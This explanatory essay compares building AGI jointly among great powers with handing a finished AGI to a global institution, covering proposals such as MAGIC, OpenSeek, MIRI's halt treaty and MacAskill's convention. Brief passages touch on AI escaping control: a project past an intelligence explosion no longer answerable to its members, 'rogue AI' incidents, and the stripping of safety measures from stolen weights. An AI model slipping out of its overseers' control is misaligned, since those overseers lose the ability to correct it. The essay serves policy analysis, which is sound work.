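# Building AGI jointly or handing it to a global institution afterwards: two routes to a single AGI project

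## What the two routes are

A single AGI project is an arrangement in which one organisation has a legal or practical monopoly on building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No such project exists. Several companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and their governments compete too. People who would prefer a single project to a race have proposed two ways to get one. In *joint creation*, the great powers agree first and then build the system together. The great powers are the states that can build AGI or stop others from building it, today chiefly the United States and China. In a *handover*, someone builds the system first and then places it at once under a new global institution.

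AGI means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Definitions of AGI vary, and Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, concede that the term has no unified definition. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets a demanding standard: the system must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, borrows a definition of superintelligence in its *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI* (February 2024). Under that definition, written by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, the system outperforms every human at a wide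 range of non-physical tasks. The institute's own announcement of the call, Jones (2024), *Realising Aspirational Futures*, requires only that it outperform human experts. The definition matters in practice because a handover needs a moment at which everyone accepts that AGI exists. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a committee of experts would, if necessary, decide when that moment has come.

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model or retrain it. Aguirre (2023) points out in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* that full access to the weights is enough to strip out any safety measures. A thief who takes the weights also avoids nearly all the expense of producing them. Training and running AI both require compute, meaning chips and data centres. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model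 of 2023, took roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that running such a model at the pace of human thought takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Even at the upper figure, the compute used for training would run one copy for about thirty years. Machines that spent three months training the model could therefore run more than a hundred copies of it afterwards, so a developer who finishes an AGI can immediately put many copies to work.

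That staff could work on AI itself. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. In 2023, Aguirre described this loop as still mostly driven by humans, with AI systems taking over more of the work at each turn. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect about a century's technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully stand in for human researchers, even if compute stops growing. Nobody knows how fast the explosion would go, how long it would last or how far one project could take it alone, and much of the disagreement over the two routes comes from different guesses about these questions.

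### Why anyone wants a single project, and what it costs

If several projects are close to AGI and the first to finish stands to gain far more than the rest, each has a reason to skimp on safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in the book *Superintelligence*, using a model in which a team's performance is its capability minus a penalty for its safety precautions. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, points out that a team that took no precautions might win the race but ruin the world, so in many versions of the model the racers take fewer precautions than they would like but do not drop them all. The guide also quotes the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who doubts that safety and performance trade off so simply, since customers may reward careful firms.

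An AGI project with a monopoly would have no close rival and so no need to hurry. Forethought values this mainly because the project could pause during an intelligence explosion, and pausing for even a few months at a time might be hugely valuable. The project could also put helpful uses of AI ahead of dangerous ones. If several countries govern it, no single country would control superintelligence, which lowers the risk of a world dictatorship.

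Security is a weaker argument for a single project than it looks. One site has fewer entry points to guard than five, and a government-backed project could spend more on guarding them. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) observes that a single project is also a more valuable target. It may attract stronger attacks earlier, before its defences are ready. If it grows large enough, it may have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects would have had combined.

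The main drawback is concentrated power, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how it would arise. By default, the project's governing board decides what goals and rules the AGI follows. If an intelligence explosion then turns AGI into superintelligence, the board gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world if it chose to. The project might build an army very quickly, disarm other states without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. At that point the project is effectively a world government. It would give power back only if it wanted to, for instance by publishing the weights.

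Forethought's 2024 note very tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do net harm. A merger would remove the competitors who have both the skill and the motive to expose misconduct, and it would leave everyone else with poorer access to advanced AI. Rules could reduce these harms, but the note finds no plan robust enough to stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules. The note considers only a merger of Western projects, to which China would likely respond by speeding up. Including China would address that concern but worsen the concentration of power, since no rival would remain anywhere. Forethought's 2026 proposal instead calls a project overseen by several governments tentatively desirable, though it also lists concentrated power among its reservations.

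### Joint creation and handover

The Future of Life Institute's call states the two routes most plainly, and it derives them from this same problem of power. If AGI turned out to be perfectly obedient, its operator would gain so much power that other states would correctly see a threat to their existence and might try to destroy the system. To avoid this, the institute concludes, the single AGI must either come from "a pre-existing cooperation of the great powers" or pass to a new global institution "right after it is produced". Aguirre, then the institute's executive director, returned to the point in a later essay, *Keep The Future Human*. Its chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* says that no existing institution could house the development of such a system without inviting immediate attack. Both routes are meant to supply the missing institution, one before the system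 exists and one after.

Three questions tell them apart.

1. When do the parties make the agreement?
2. Who is party to it?
3. What do they share: the work of building, control of the weights, votes over decisions, or the benefits?

In joint creation, the great powers agree to build AGI together before it exists, and they share both the work and the results. One example is MAGIC, a consortium proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The United States and China might champion it, any state could join, and its members would forbid every other training run above a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues chose to police compute because chips are physical objects, which inspectors can find and count far more easily than algorithms. All signatories would receive benefits, but they would not all see the research, since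 some of it could make dangerous systems stronger. MAGIC would vet findings before passing them even to scientists from member states.

A plan can therefore share some things more widely than others. Under Forethought's proposal, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. But the weights would be encrypted and split among the founding countries, and unlocking them would require the consent of two thirds of the founders. Countries outside the project that agreed to stop training the most advanced models would hold a tenth of the equity. China is not among the founders, although Forethought would encourage it to join, so the project would be built jointly by allies rather than by the great powers.

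In a handover, the builder works alone, and the transfer takes effect only once AGI exists. The builder then shares control, votes and benefits with whichever states the new institution admits. Even if the builder promised the transfer years ahead and governments drew up the institution's charter in advance, this would still be a handover, because one party would hold a finished AGI alone for some time. The call covers this route in half a sentence and does not specify who would found the institution or how long "right after" may last.

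Both routes could lead to the same arrangement, such as the one described in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025), a study funded through the institute's call. The study starts from a world that already has one AGI and describes the agency in charge of it, which has backing from the United Nations, the engineers' association IEEE, governments and companies.

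A hypothetical example shows the difference between the two routes. Arvia and Belmar are rival powers. A laboratory in Arvia is perhaps two years from AGI, and Belmar's best laboratory is a year behind it.

In the joint creation version of the story, both governments first sign a treaty, then close their own large training runs and send their engineers to a common site in a neutral country. They split the weights so that neither can run the system without the other, take equal votes, and divide the income by a formula they fixed at the start. Three years later the site produces an AGI, and neither country has had one to itself at any point.

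The handover version of the story starts without a treaty. Arvia's laboratory finishes in two years, and Belmar's generals begin to plan sabotage. Arvia's government announces that it will give the system to a new World AGI Authority, on whose board Belmar and forty other states will sit. Arvia can still change its mind for the next seven weeks, until it moves the weights to the Authority's data centre, deletes its own copies and lets inspectors look for others. Belmar now has a vote on the board and a share of the system's benefits, but its engineers did not build the system and do not know its inner workings.

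### The two routes among other global solutions

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, provide a wider map. A local solution, in their terms, makes one particular AI safe. A global solution ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous, including those that other people build. They sort the global solutions into four groups, mainly by how many advanced AIs the world ends up with:

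- **No AI.** Governments ban AGI, or something else prevents its creation or use.
- **One AI.** The first superintelligent AI prevents the creation of any others.
- **A net of AIs.** Many AIs balance and police each other, so that no rogue system can take over.
- **Humans inside AI.** People become part of the system, for instance through brain implants or digital copies of human minds.

Joint creation and handover both belong to the one-AI group. In that group, Turchin and colleagues distinguish a first AI that takes over the world, by force or by peaceful means such as commercial success, from a first AI that results from collective effort. Joint creation fits the collective type exactly. One example is an "AI CERN", named after the European physics laboratory, in which an international collaboration builds what the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called an AI Nanny. This system would be somewhat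 more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a great many robots. It would keep the planet under control while people work out how to build something more powerful safely.

Turchin and colleagues think that an AI Nanny from a large international project would probably be fairly safe. They imagine it as a mass of opaque neural networks that could not easily improve itself and would be too large to leak onto the internet. The argument about size now looks weak, because a state that stole a model too big for a home computer could still run it in a data centre. Both Hausenloy and colleagues and Forethought plan for very strict security for that reason. Turchin and colleagues also report Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection that making the Nanny safe would mean solving nearly all the safety problems it was supposed to postpone.

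They worry more about the politics, because creating an AI Nanny may need a united world government, which they think is unlikely to form peacefully under current conditions. Most countries might give up their sovereignty to the United Nations for this purpose after a shock, such as a computer virus built on narrow AI wrecking infrastructure across the world, or the first self-improving AI failing spectacularly. Without such a shock, it may already be too late, because so many companies run their own projects and so much hardware and published research is available. They conclude that the world lacks the coordination for an AI Nanny, and they prefer measures that could spread from one developer to the next, such as selling AI safety as a service.

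These are judgements, unsupported by any model or historical data in the paper. The paper also assumes a world government, which joint creation doesn't strictly need, since two great powers can run a laboratory together and remain separate states. Turchin and colleagues argue, when discussing a ban on AI, that an agency with the power to shut down every other AI project by force would function as a world government, whatever its name. That argument also answers the objection about joint creation.

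The classification has no separate entry for handover, which starts in one branch, with an AI that a single company or superpower has built, and ends in the other, under collective control. The starting point is risky, according to the paper, because a state that deliberately built an AI to suppress all others might provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike before the AI was ready.

### Where the routes part

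- Would the great powers bind themselves to a common project before AGI exists?
- Would a builder who had AGI really give it up, or would the handover fail as a commitment problem, in which the promiser later has both the power and the motive to break the promise?
- Could partners who distrust each other share one system without any of them seizing or copying it?
- Would there be time to set up either arrangement before an intelligence explosion had run its course, and would there still be only one AGI to govern?

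## The case for building AGI jointly under a great-power agreement

People who want their own country to build AGI first usually point to what a rival might do with it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both hold that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. It also cites a commission that advises the US Congress on China, which in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Supporters of joint creation share the fear of a rival's AGI. They argue that each power has good reason to fear the other building AGI first, so both should settle who controls it before either has it.

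### Why agree early

According to Shulman and Armstrong (2011), the speed of research poses a greater military danger than AI weapons do. A state whose drones are slightly worse than its rival's can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But if only one state has advanced AI for a few months and uses it to start an intelligence explosion, its rival may fall many generations behind in technology. That lead might let the first state disarm a nuclear power safely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models around seven months ahead of those from China, the other leading country, so the current gap is about as long as the one in this scenario.

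Goldstein and Salib (2025) add in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that war could break out before either country won such a race, because the one falling behind would have a strong incentive to attack while it still could. If both countries got powerful AI at the same time, the balance of power would stay as it is, and each would give up only the chance to rule the world.

That sacrifice is smallest at the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government of Arvia, the country with the leading laboratory in the earlier example, values sole control of AGI at 100, shared control at 70, and either defeat or a catastrophic accident at 0. It thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a race, and that the risk of a catastrophe for everyone is 20 per cent in a race and 5 per cent in a joint project. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 and sharing is worth 0.95 × 70 = 66.5,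 so Arvia should sign. Once its laboratory has a working AGI, Arvia is choosing between a certain 100 and 70, so it no longer has a reason to share. The argument fails if Arvia is confident enough of winning, since at a 90 per cent chance racing is worth 72, more than sharing. Whether real governments are that confident is a separate question.

The other half of the case is that a race pushes competitors to skimp on safety, even though a disaster would harm everyone. In Shulman and Armstrong's example, a developer gives its AI systems more computing power so that they think faster or work in greater numbers, but people can then no longer supervise them in detail. In a race somebody may do this anyway, and the lead will tend to pass to whichever power is most optimistic or most cavalier about the danger.

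Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied this pressure with a mathematical model much like the one in Bostrom's book. They calculated how much care each team takes at equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing only its own choice. More teams and more enmity between them can each make a disaster more likely, especially where taking risks matters more than skill. A joint project should reduce both the number of teams and the enmity. More information about the teams' progress also raises the danger, a result the researchers call surprising. This suggests that rivals who only share information about their progress could end up less safe than rivals who merge.

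Goldstein and Salib call a treaty banning AGI a nonstarter, though it would also end the race. Giving up missiles frees money for things like hospitals, but a country that gives up advanced AI loses the cures and wealth it could bring along with the weapons. And because a second copy of software costs almost nothing, unlike a second missile, the leader can let its rival catch up at once by sharing. Shulman and Armstrong similarly thought in 2011 that restricting a useful technology because of a distant danger would be very hard politically, but that the powers might gain a great deal by agreeing to develop AI more carefully and share the benefits.

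### Early work on agreements

Sceptics doubted that regulation could slow AI down for long enough to make it safe, because competition between jurisdictions would defeat the rules. Some cited the failures of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examined how far that comparison holds. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong argued that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but will find it harder. Bomb-makers need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI developers need only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch both throughout every member's territory. Other states can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty after the fact, but a state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand any sanctions.

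They also suggested that AI itself might make agreements easier to enforce. If early systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use the systems to impose safety rules and then take the later steps slowly. Such systems would come too late to help the great powers reach their first agreement, and if only one country acquired them, that country would rule. But they could help an existing joint project enforce the ban on its competitors.

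In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues report on a 2018 workshop about AGI and the great powers, held by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with new technologies. They advised the parties to start by cooperating on concrete, lower-stakes matters, so that precedents and institutions would exist when the stakes rose. They also wanted a lasting community of experts and decision-makers who trusted each other and could coordinate quickly. They did not propose a joint project, and thought that talk of a "CERN for AI" might help but might not outweigh the strong incentives to compete. They also concluded that no coordination effort could succeed if it ignored its own vulnerability to cyberattack.

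They are cautious because AGI differs from earlier races in three ways. It promises private profit in a way that nuclear weapons do not. Dangerous AI work is also harder to detect than rocket sites and nuclear plants, which satellites can spot, because it looks much like harmless AI work. Finally, joint space projects such as the International Space Station attract partners because they can often outspend anyone who stays out. Even small groups might conceivably be able to afford AGI, which would give them less reason to join a coalition. That last worry has eased for now. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which small groups cannot easily afford.

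### Three designs

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a consortium, MAGIC, that combines a single laboratory with a worldwide ban on its competitors. Goldstein and Salib propose a US–China laboratory without a ban, and suggest calling it OpenSeek. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until it is safe to build. They would first halt everyone's development, and a joint project might follow.

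| Design | Who joins | What it bans outside | Who holds the weights | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state that signs, perhaps led by the US and China | Training runs above a set limit | Unsettled | All signatories |
| OpenSeek | The US and China | Nothing | Apparently both countries, each with its own version | The two countries |
| MIRI's halt | The US and China first, then as many states as possible | Training runs above a set limit, for members as well as outsiders | The present owners | Members, through continued use of existing AI |

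### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues object to checking AI systems after developers have built them. They argue that a system may gain abilities rapidly during training, so an overseer must be able to stop a run midway. They infer that the work has to happen in one place, under constant watch, while everyone else stops. They set political feasibility aside and describe MAGIC as one possible future. They suggest it might begin with national bans in the United States and a few other countries that together oversee most advanced AI development, followed by a treaty that builds on those bans.

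The ban would set two limits on the compute used in a training run. Runs above the lower limit would have to meet national requirements for reporting and audits, and governments would prohibit runs above the higher limit by default. Cloud computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, would block the forbidden runs, and the signatories would verify one another's enforcement. The signatories would also keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

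In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested limiting training outside MAGIC to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a tenth of Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4. Such a limit weakens with time, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that trend has held for the three years since, 10²⁴ operations now achieve roughly what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ in 2023, which is more than GPT-4 used. Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw this and would lower the limit over time. Each reduction would bring more laboratories, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers, under inspection.

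MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and redesign them until they could prove them safe. They would make the models more capable only after that, and slowly. If they could not prove safety, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. The laboratory would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore, with its hardware cut off from the internet. Staff would know only their own part of the work, and their contracts would forbid similar work elsewhere after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that these arrangements could slow safety research, which probably advances faster when different groups try different approaches. As a compromise, they suggest fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, though these would be harder to guard than a single one.

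Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would hold the weights of MAGIC's models. The isolated hardware implies that the weights would stay on site during research. But they expect member states to deploy general-purpose systems once MAGIC has made them controllable, which would require a decision about who holds the weights. MAGIC could run the systems itself and give members access, but it would then control a large part of the world economy. Or it could give each member a copy, but any member could then strip out the safety measures.

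Benefits are easier to share in the early years. MAGIC would first produce scientific results from narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A cure for a disease costs little to share with one more country. Later, when general systems do much of the work people are now paid to do, members would need a formula for dividing the income. Hausenloy and colleagues say the division should be equitable but do not supply the formula.

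### OpenSeek

Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China share a laboratory and make it the best in the world. Each country would then know that it had the best model available, because it would have the laboratory's. They argue that a simpler agreement, in which each country promised to give the other its best model, would not provide this assurance, because either could build a better one in secret and hand over the second best.

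The first step is to merge a leading laboratory from each country, say OpenAI and DeepSeek, and recruit the best researchers with the highest pay. Both governments would then direct their AI investment to the new laboratory, which could quickly acquire the world's largest stock of compute. Its researchers would exchange ideas as engineers from rival firms do at Silicon Valley parties, but with the approval of both owners.

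The laboratory would train one base model and then adapt it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. Finally, the two countries would split the compute for running the models roughly equally. Otherwise they would not be equal in practice, since a country with 10,000 times as much compute as the other could run 10,000 times as many copies.

Each country would presumably hold the weights of its own version, although Goldstein and Salib do not discuss who would hold them. The benefits would go to the two owners, and the plan gives other states no share of them and no role in governing the project.

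OpenSeek needs no worldwide inspection of private training, which makes it simpler to start than MAGIC. But either government could still run a secret laboratory. American and Chinese researchers would both carry home what they learnt, and a government that added a private breakthrough to this shared knowledge would be ahead again. Goldstein and Salib rely on OpenSeek's money and talent to keep any side project behind. That is plausible as long as both governments send OpenSeek most of their resources, and each would need to check that the other was doing so. OpenSeek would also be a single AGI project only in a loose sense, because it would have no legal monopoly and any practical monopoly would last only while it stayed ahead.

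### A halt first, and perhaps a project later

Scher and colleagues doubt that ending the race would be enough. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, or make it reliably pursue goals that people would accept, and they see no reason to think an international body would know better than a company. They mention joint projects such as MAGIC as one of several strategies, but argue that the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence until the catastrophic risks are under control, which might take decades. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it would halt development well before that point, before anyone built an AGI able to automate AI research.

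The agreement has to be global. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two countries would therefore lead a coalition open to all states. They would govern it through an Executive Council on which each has a veto, and other powerful states might join the council later.

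Members would forbid all training runs above 10²⁴ operations, including their own. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, members would also have to place every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) in facilities open to inspection. This threshold fits the training limits, since sixteen H100s at full speed take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Because better algorithms would undermine any limit on compute, the treaty would also restrict research into them. Members would try to keep AI chips away from states that stayed out. If anyone persisted in building superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on the hardware.

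During the halt, developers keep their models rather than pooling them, and other governments gain access only if the owners agree. However, the coalition's technical body may demand copies of new models from the monitored runs. Members can still use today's AI, and the technical body can make exceptions for safe applications such as self-driving cars and medicine.

Scher and colleagues mention a joint project only among the conditions for lifting the limits. They write that these "may include" a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution. They leave the details open. Halting first appeals to supporters of joint creation because it prolongs the period in which sharing requires the least sacrifice, when nobody has AGI or is about to get it.

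Finke looks more closely at the move from a halt to a global project. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training compute, and it compares events that might justify raising the limit. In order of importance, a good trigger should track the real level of risk, respect each member's sovereignty, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke rates the creation of a global AI project medium for tracking risk, low for respecting sovereignty, high for ease of verification and low for success in earlier treaties.

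Everyone can see whether a joint AGI project exists, but its existence does not make AI safe. The project would give its members better conditions for balancing development against safety research, but they would still have to decide when to go further. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the risk better than the project's existence does, though it is harder to verify. If a treaty limited AI development until a joint project existed and named a particular state as a necessary member, that state could keep the limits in force by refusing to take part.

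So Finke instead recommends limits that would last five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions for safe development and put them to the members. If the members could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. In extraordinary circumstances a member could leave with four months' notice, a period Finke bases on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. The shorter period protects sovereignty better but gives the remaining members less time to react if a great power leaves to race.

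### Would a joint project bring AGI sooner?

Many supporters of a single project want it in order to slow AGI development down, but a project with the best researchers, public money and chips of two superpowers might well be faster than either country alone. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that MAGIC's mandate is to build powerful models "as safely as possible", not as soon as possible. The mandate alone would be a weak defence, since governments can change it. The ban on competitors strengthens it, because MAGIC would lose nothing by waiting.

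Unlike MAGIC, OpenSeek leaves other laboratories free to race. Its owners can trust it only while it has the best model, so it must move at least as fast as the quickest of them. Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to monitor for safety more responsibly than two rivals would, because neither country would fear falling behind the other. That is reasonable, but the laboratory would still be under pressure to race if a private company or a third country were close behind. A ban on outside training would solve this problem, but OpenSeek would then need inspectors, as MAGIC does.

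Even a slow project could help outsiders build AGI sooner, so MAGIC would restrict access to its findings. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of research that achieves the same ability with a smaller model that is easier to understand. If the method leaked, someone could apply it to the largest models and make them far more capable.

MIRI's halt avoids the objection only while the halt lasts, because members keep their chips and a project that pooled them afterwards could move very quickly. Finke's suggestion that members raise the limit in small steps would help if they were willing to stop between steps.

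### Would the project outgrow its members?

Finke warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member state, and so doubts that many governments would work to create one. If every great power joined, no rival would be left to check the project.

OpenSeek divides power between the two countries. The laboratory trains the models, but each country has its own version and about half of the compute for running them, so neither depends on the laboratory's goodwill. The drawback is that each government holds a system it could retrain for war or use to start its own intelligence explosion.

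MAGIC concentrates power in one institution, so it needs internal checks, which Hausenloy and colleagues do not describe in detail. It could adopt two from other proposals. A veto for each great power, as in MIRI's Executive Council, would prevent any one of them from lawfully using the project against another. Splitting the encrypted weights among the founders, as Forethought proposes, would make it physically harder to defy a veto. Neither check would stop the great powers from acting together against everyone else.

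Scher and colleagues respond to a similar worry, that their own treaty could serve authoritarian ends, by comparing it with the present course. If a private company builds an obedient superintelligence, they argue, between one and ten people might control it. Even a badly governed consortium might be better than that. But the comparison supports a halt more clearly than a joint project, because a joint project might eventually build a superintelligence that someone could control, which a halt would prevent.

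Their draft also discusses stronger tools against a state that withdraws, which members could also use against a joint project. Governments could install switches that let any of them permanently disable the project's chips, or require chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They could also put the data centres in third countries, which could seize them. These measures would have to be in place early and survive sabotage and deception by the partners. Shulman and Armstrong's point about treaty-breakers also applies here. Once a project has gone through an intelligence explosion, its members may no longer be able to force it to do anything.

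## The case for placing AGI under a new global institution once it is built

A handover lets governments leave the hard bargaining until AGI exists. Until then, the builder continues its work and other states keep their own programmes. Joint creation would instead require rival governments to merge their most valuable research based on a forecast. However, fewer people have written detailed plans for a handover, and most of the existing plans cover only part of the process.

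### Why wait until the system exists

Governments seem to take runaway AI seriously when it looks close. When American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, the delegation dismissed their worries as academic, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Two years later, fear of a breakthrough led the two governments to resume talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes a new dialogue on AI risk that followed a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Before the dialogue's September session, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that recent incidents with rogue AI had made the talks critical.

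This is thin evidence. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the failure of 2024 partly to the make-up of the delegations, and want the new dialogue to stay a modest exchange of technical practices. The Center for American Progress warned against expecting a treaty from the September session. The two governments also returned to talks over fears of a breakthrough, before anyone had built AGI. If warning signs are enough to bring them back, those signs might also come early enough for them to build AGI jointly.

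Jerome Glenn, head of the futures research organisation the Millennium Project, compares the AGI race to the Cold War in *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article for the Club of Rome. Many people then thought a nuclear world war was inevitable, but shared fear of an uncontrolled arms race led to agreements to manage it. Glenn expects shared fear of an AGI race to have the same effect. The nuclear powers made those agreements after they had the weapons, which fits the case for a handover, although Glenn wants states to start work on AGI now.

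A finished system would also give negotiators something definite to govern. Until it exists, they have to guess what to regulate, and the guesses differ enormously. In *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, Christoph (2024) includes training runs above 1,000 petaflop-days in the definition of AGI development. That is about 8.6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4, which almost nobody calls an AGI. South Korean and Chinese rules single out advanced systems at around 10²⁶ operations, more than a thousand times Christoph's figure, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. Once an AGI exists, negotiators could test what it does, count the chips it needs and name the company and the state that hold it. But an AGI that is improving itself may be a different system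 by the time they finish, so a handover almost certainly needs a pause.

Negotiators might also get better help from AI systems close to AGI, which could draft treaty clauses, search them for loopholes and work out how each would affect each country, all in hours. Some people would give AI a lasting role. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* reports that a mixed system of humans and AI came out best in an international study of ways to govern the transition to AGI. But the best help would probably come from AGI's builder. If Arvia's AGI drafts the charter, Belmar's delegates have to consider whether Arvia trained it to favour Arvia.

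Finally, a builder with a long lead might be able to found an institution that equal rivals could not. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) discuss what to do if new technology makes a catastrophic failure of coordination more likely. One possibility they raise is to prefer paths of development that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage. That actor could then stabilise the world if necessary, for instance by putting the dangerous technology under central control. It could also use the same advantage to keep the technology for itself.

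### From trigger to treaties

A complete handover has five steps:

1. Experts declare that AGI has arrived or is about to arrive.
2. Developers pause, so that the technology does not outrun the talks.
3. States meet.
4. They write a charter for the institution that will hold the system.
5. The builder transfers the weights, the compute and the authority to give the system orders.

In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought set out a plan for a global convention on the intelligence explosion, where states would draft treaties. The convention would not itself transfer an AI system to anyone, but it is an example of how a handover might begin.

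MacAskill's trigger is the start of the intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide whether the world had crossed that threshold, guided by technical tests, figures for investment in AI and economic statistics. The panel should act before AI systems could seriously threaten to take over, and before one country becomes far more powerful than the rest. Until one does, other states could still steal the leader's model weights, refuse to supply essential equipment or even threaten nuclear retaliation, so the leader would have reason to listen to them. But the panel should wait until an explosion is plainly near enough for ordinary politicians to care about, and until AI can help with the deliberations.

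Declaring a threshold also has a political purpose. AI progress speeds up gradually, so there is no obvious time to respond. An announcement that the intelligence explosion has begun would give politicians a moment to act and campaigners something to rally around. If everyone expected the announcement, think tanks would also have a reason to prepare treaties years ahead.

The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel had ruled. MacAskill thinks it could do this without losing its lead, since it would probably be more than a month ahead of its rivals. Finke estimates the American lead at seven months. At current rates of progress, China would then close only about a seventh of the gap even if it ignored the pause.

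During that month the United States would host the convention. Any other country could send delegates if it verifiably paused its frontier development and refrained from aggression such as stealing model weights. The delegates would provide input, but the United States would probably make the main decisions. MacAskill compares this with the founding of the United Nations, when countries could earn membership partly by joining the war against the Axis powers, and the United States wrote almost all of the charter. He considered giving other countries more power but thought it much less politically feasible.

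The agenda is much wider than AI. Delegates would decide whether to restrict further AI development, how much to spend on safety and who may have superintelligence. They would also draft rules for new weapons of mass destruction, for resources in space and the oceans, and for the rights of digital minds, and look for ways to protect democracy once armies and police forces no longer need people. MacAskill groups these subjects because they would all become urgent at about the same time and a treaty on one could undermine a treaty on another. Grouping them also gives states more to trade when negotiating a handover. For example, a state that gets little say over AGI might accept a guaranteed share of the resources in space.

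### The doubts about the convention

MacAskill calls the plan a high-level sketch that might fail once someone fills in the details, and he no longer plans to pursue it. He notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both turned out to be rather weak, even though a global federation to prevent another world war probably looked excellent in theory in the 1910s. He takes some comfort from narrower treaties that worked better, such as those on chemical weapons and the ozone layer.

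The harder problem is that treaties signed during the pause may not bind a country that will soon have all the power. He replies that the United States might choose to keep them anyway, or that the delegates could guarantee compliance, for example by agreeing that all further AI development must go through an international collaboration. That agreement would make the convention a late form of joint creation, in which the leader is already close to AGI when it takes on partners.

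The proposal also depends on how quickly AI advances. If it goes from the threshold to superintelligence within days or weeks, the delegates will arrive too late, and if it takes many years, ordinary politics can settle the same questions. MacAskill's best guess is that progress will ramp up over months or a few years. The leader must also be far enough ahead to stop for a month. The pause gives slower countries an extra month to steal the model weights, although he expects most of them to gain more by sending delegates.

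Others doubt that the trigger would be reliable. The panel might announce an explosion because a model had passed some test, even though progress was not exploding. Or everyone might wait for a dramatic moment that never comes and neglect dangers that build up gradually. Scepticism about the explosion could help in one respect, because a government may promise more if it thinks it will never have to keep the promise.

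*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes that the powers sign a treaty now, with limits that would apply only when a serious threat, such as loss of control, came too close. They would not need to agree on when AGI will arrive or begin bargaining in the month it does. A handover could use the same design, with a charter that takes effect only once the panel has ruled.

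### What the builder would have to transfer

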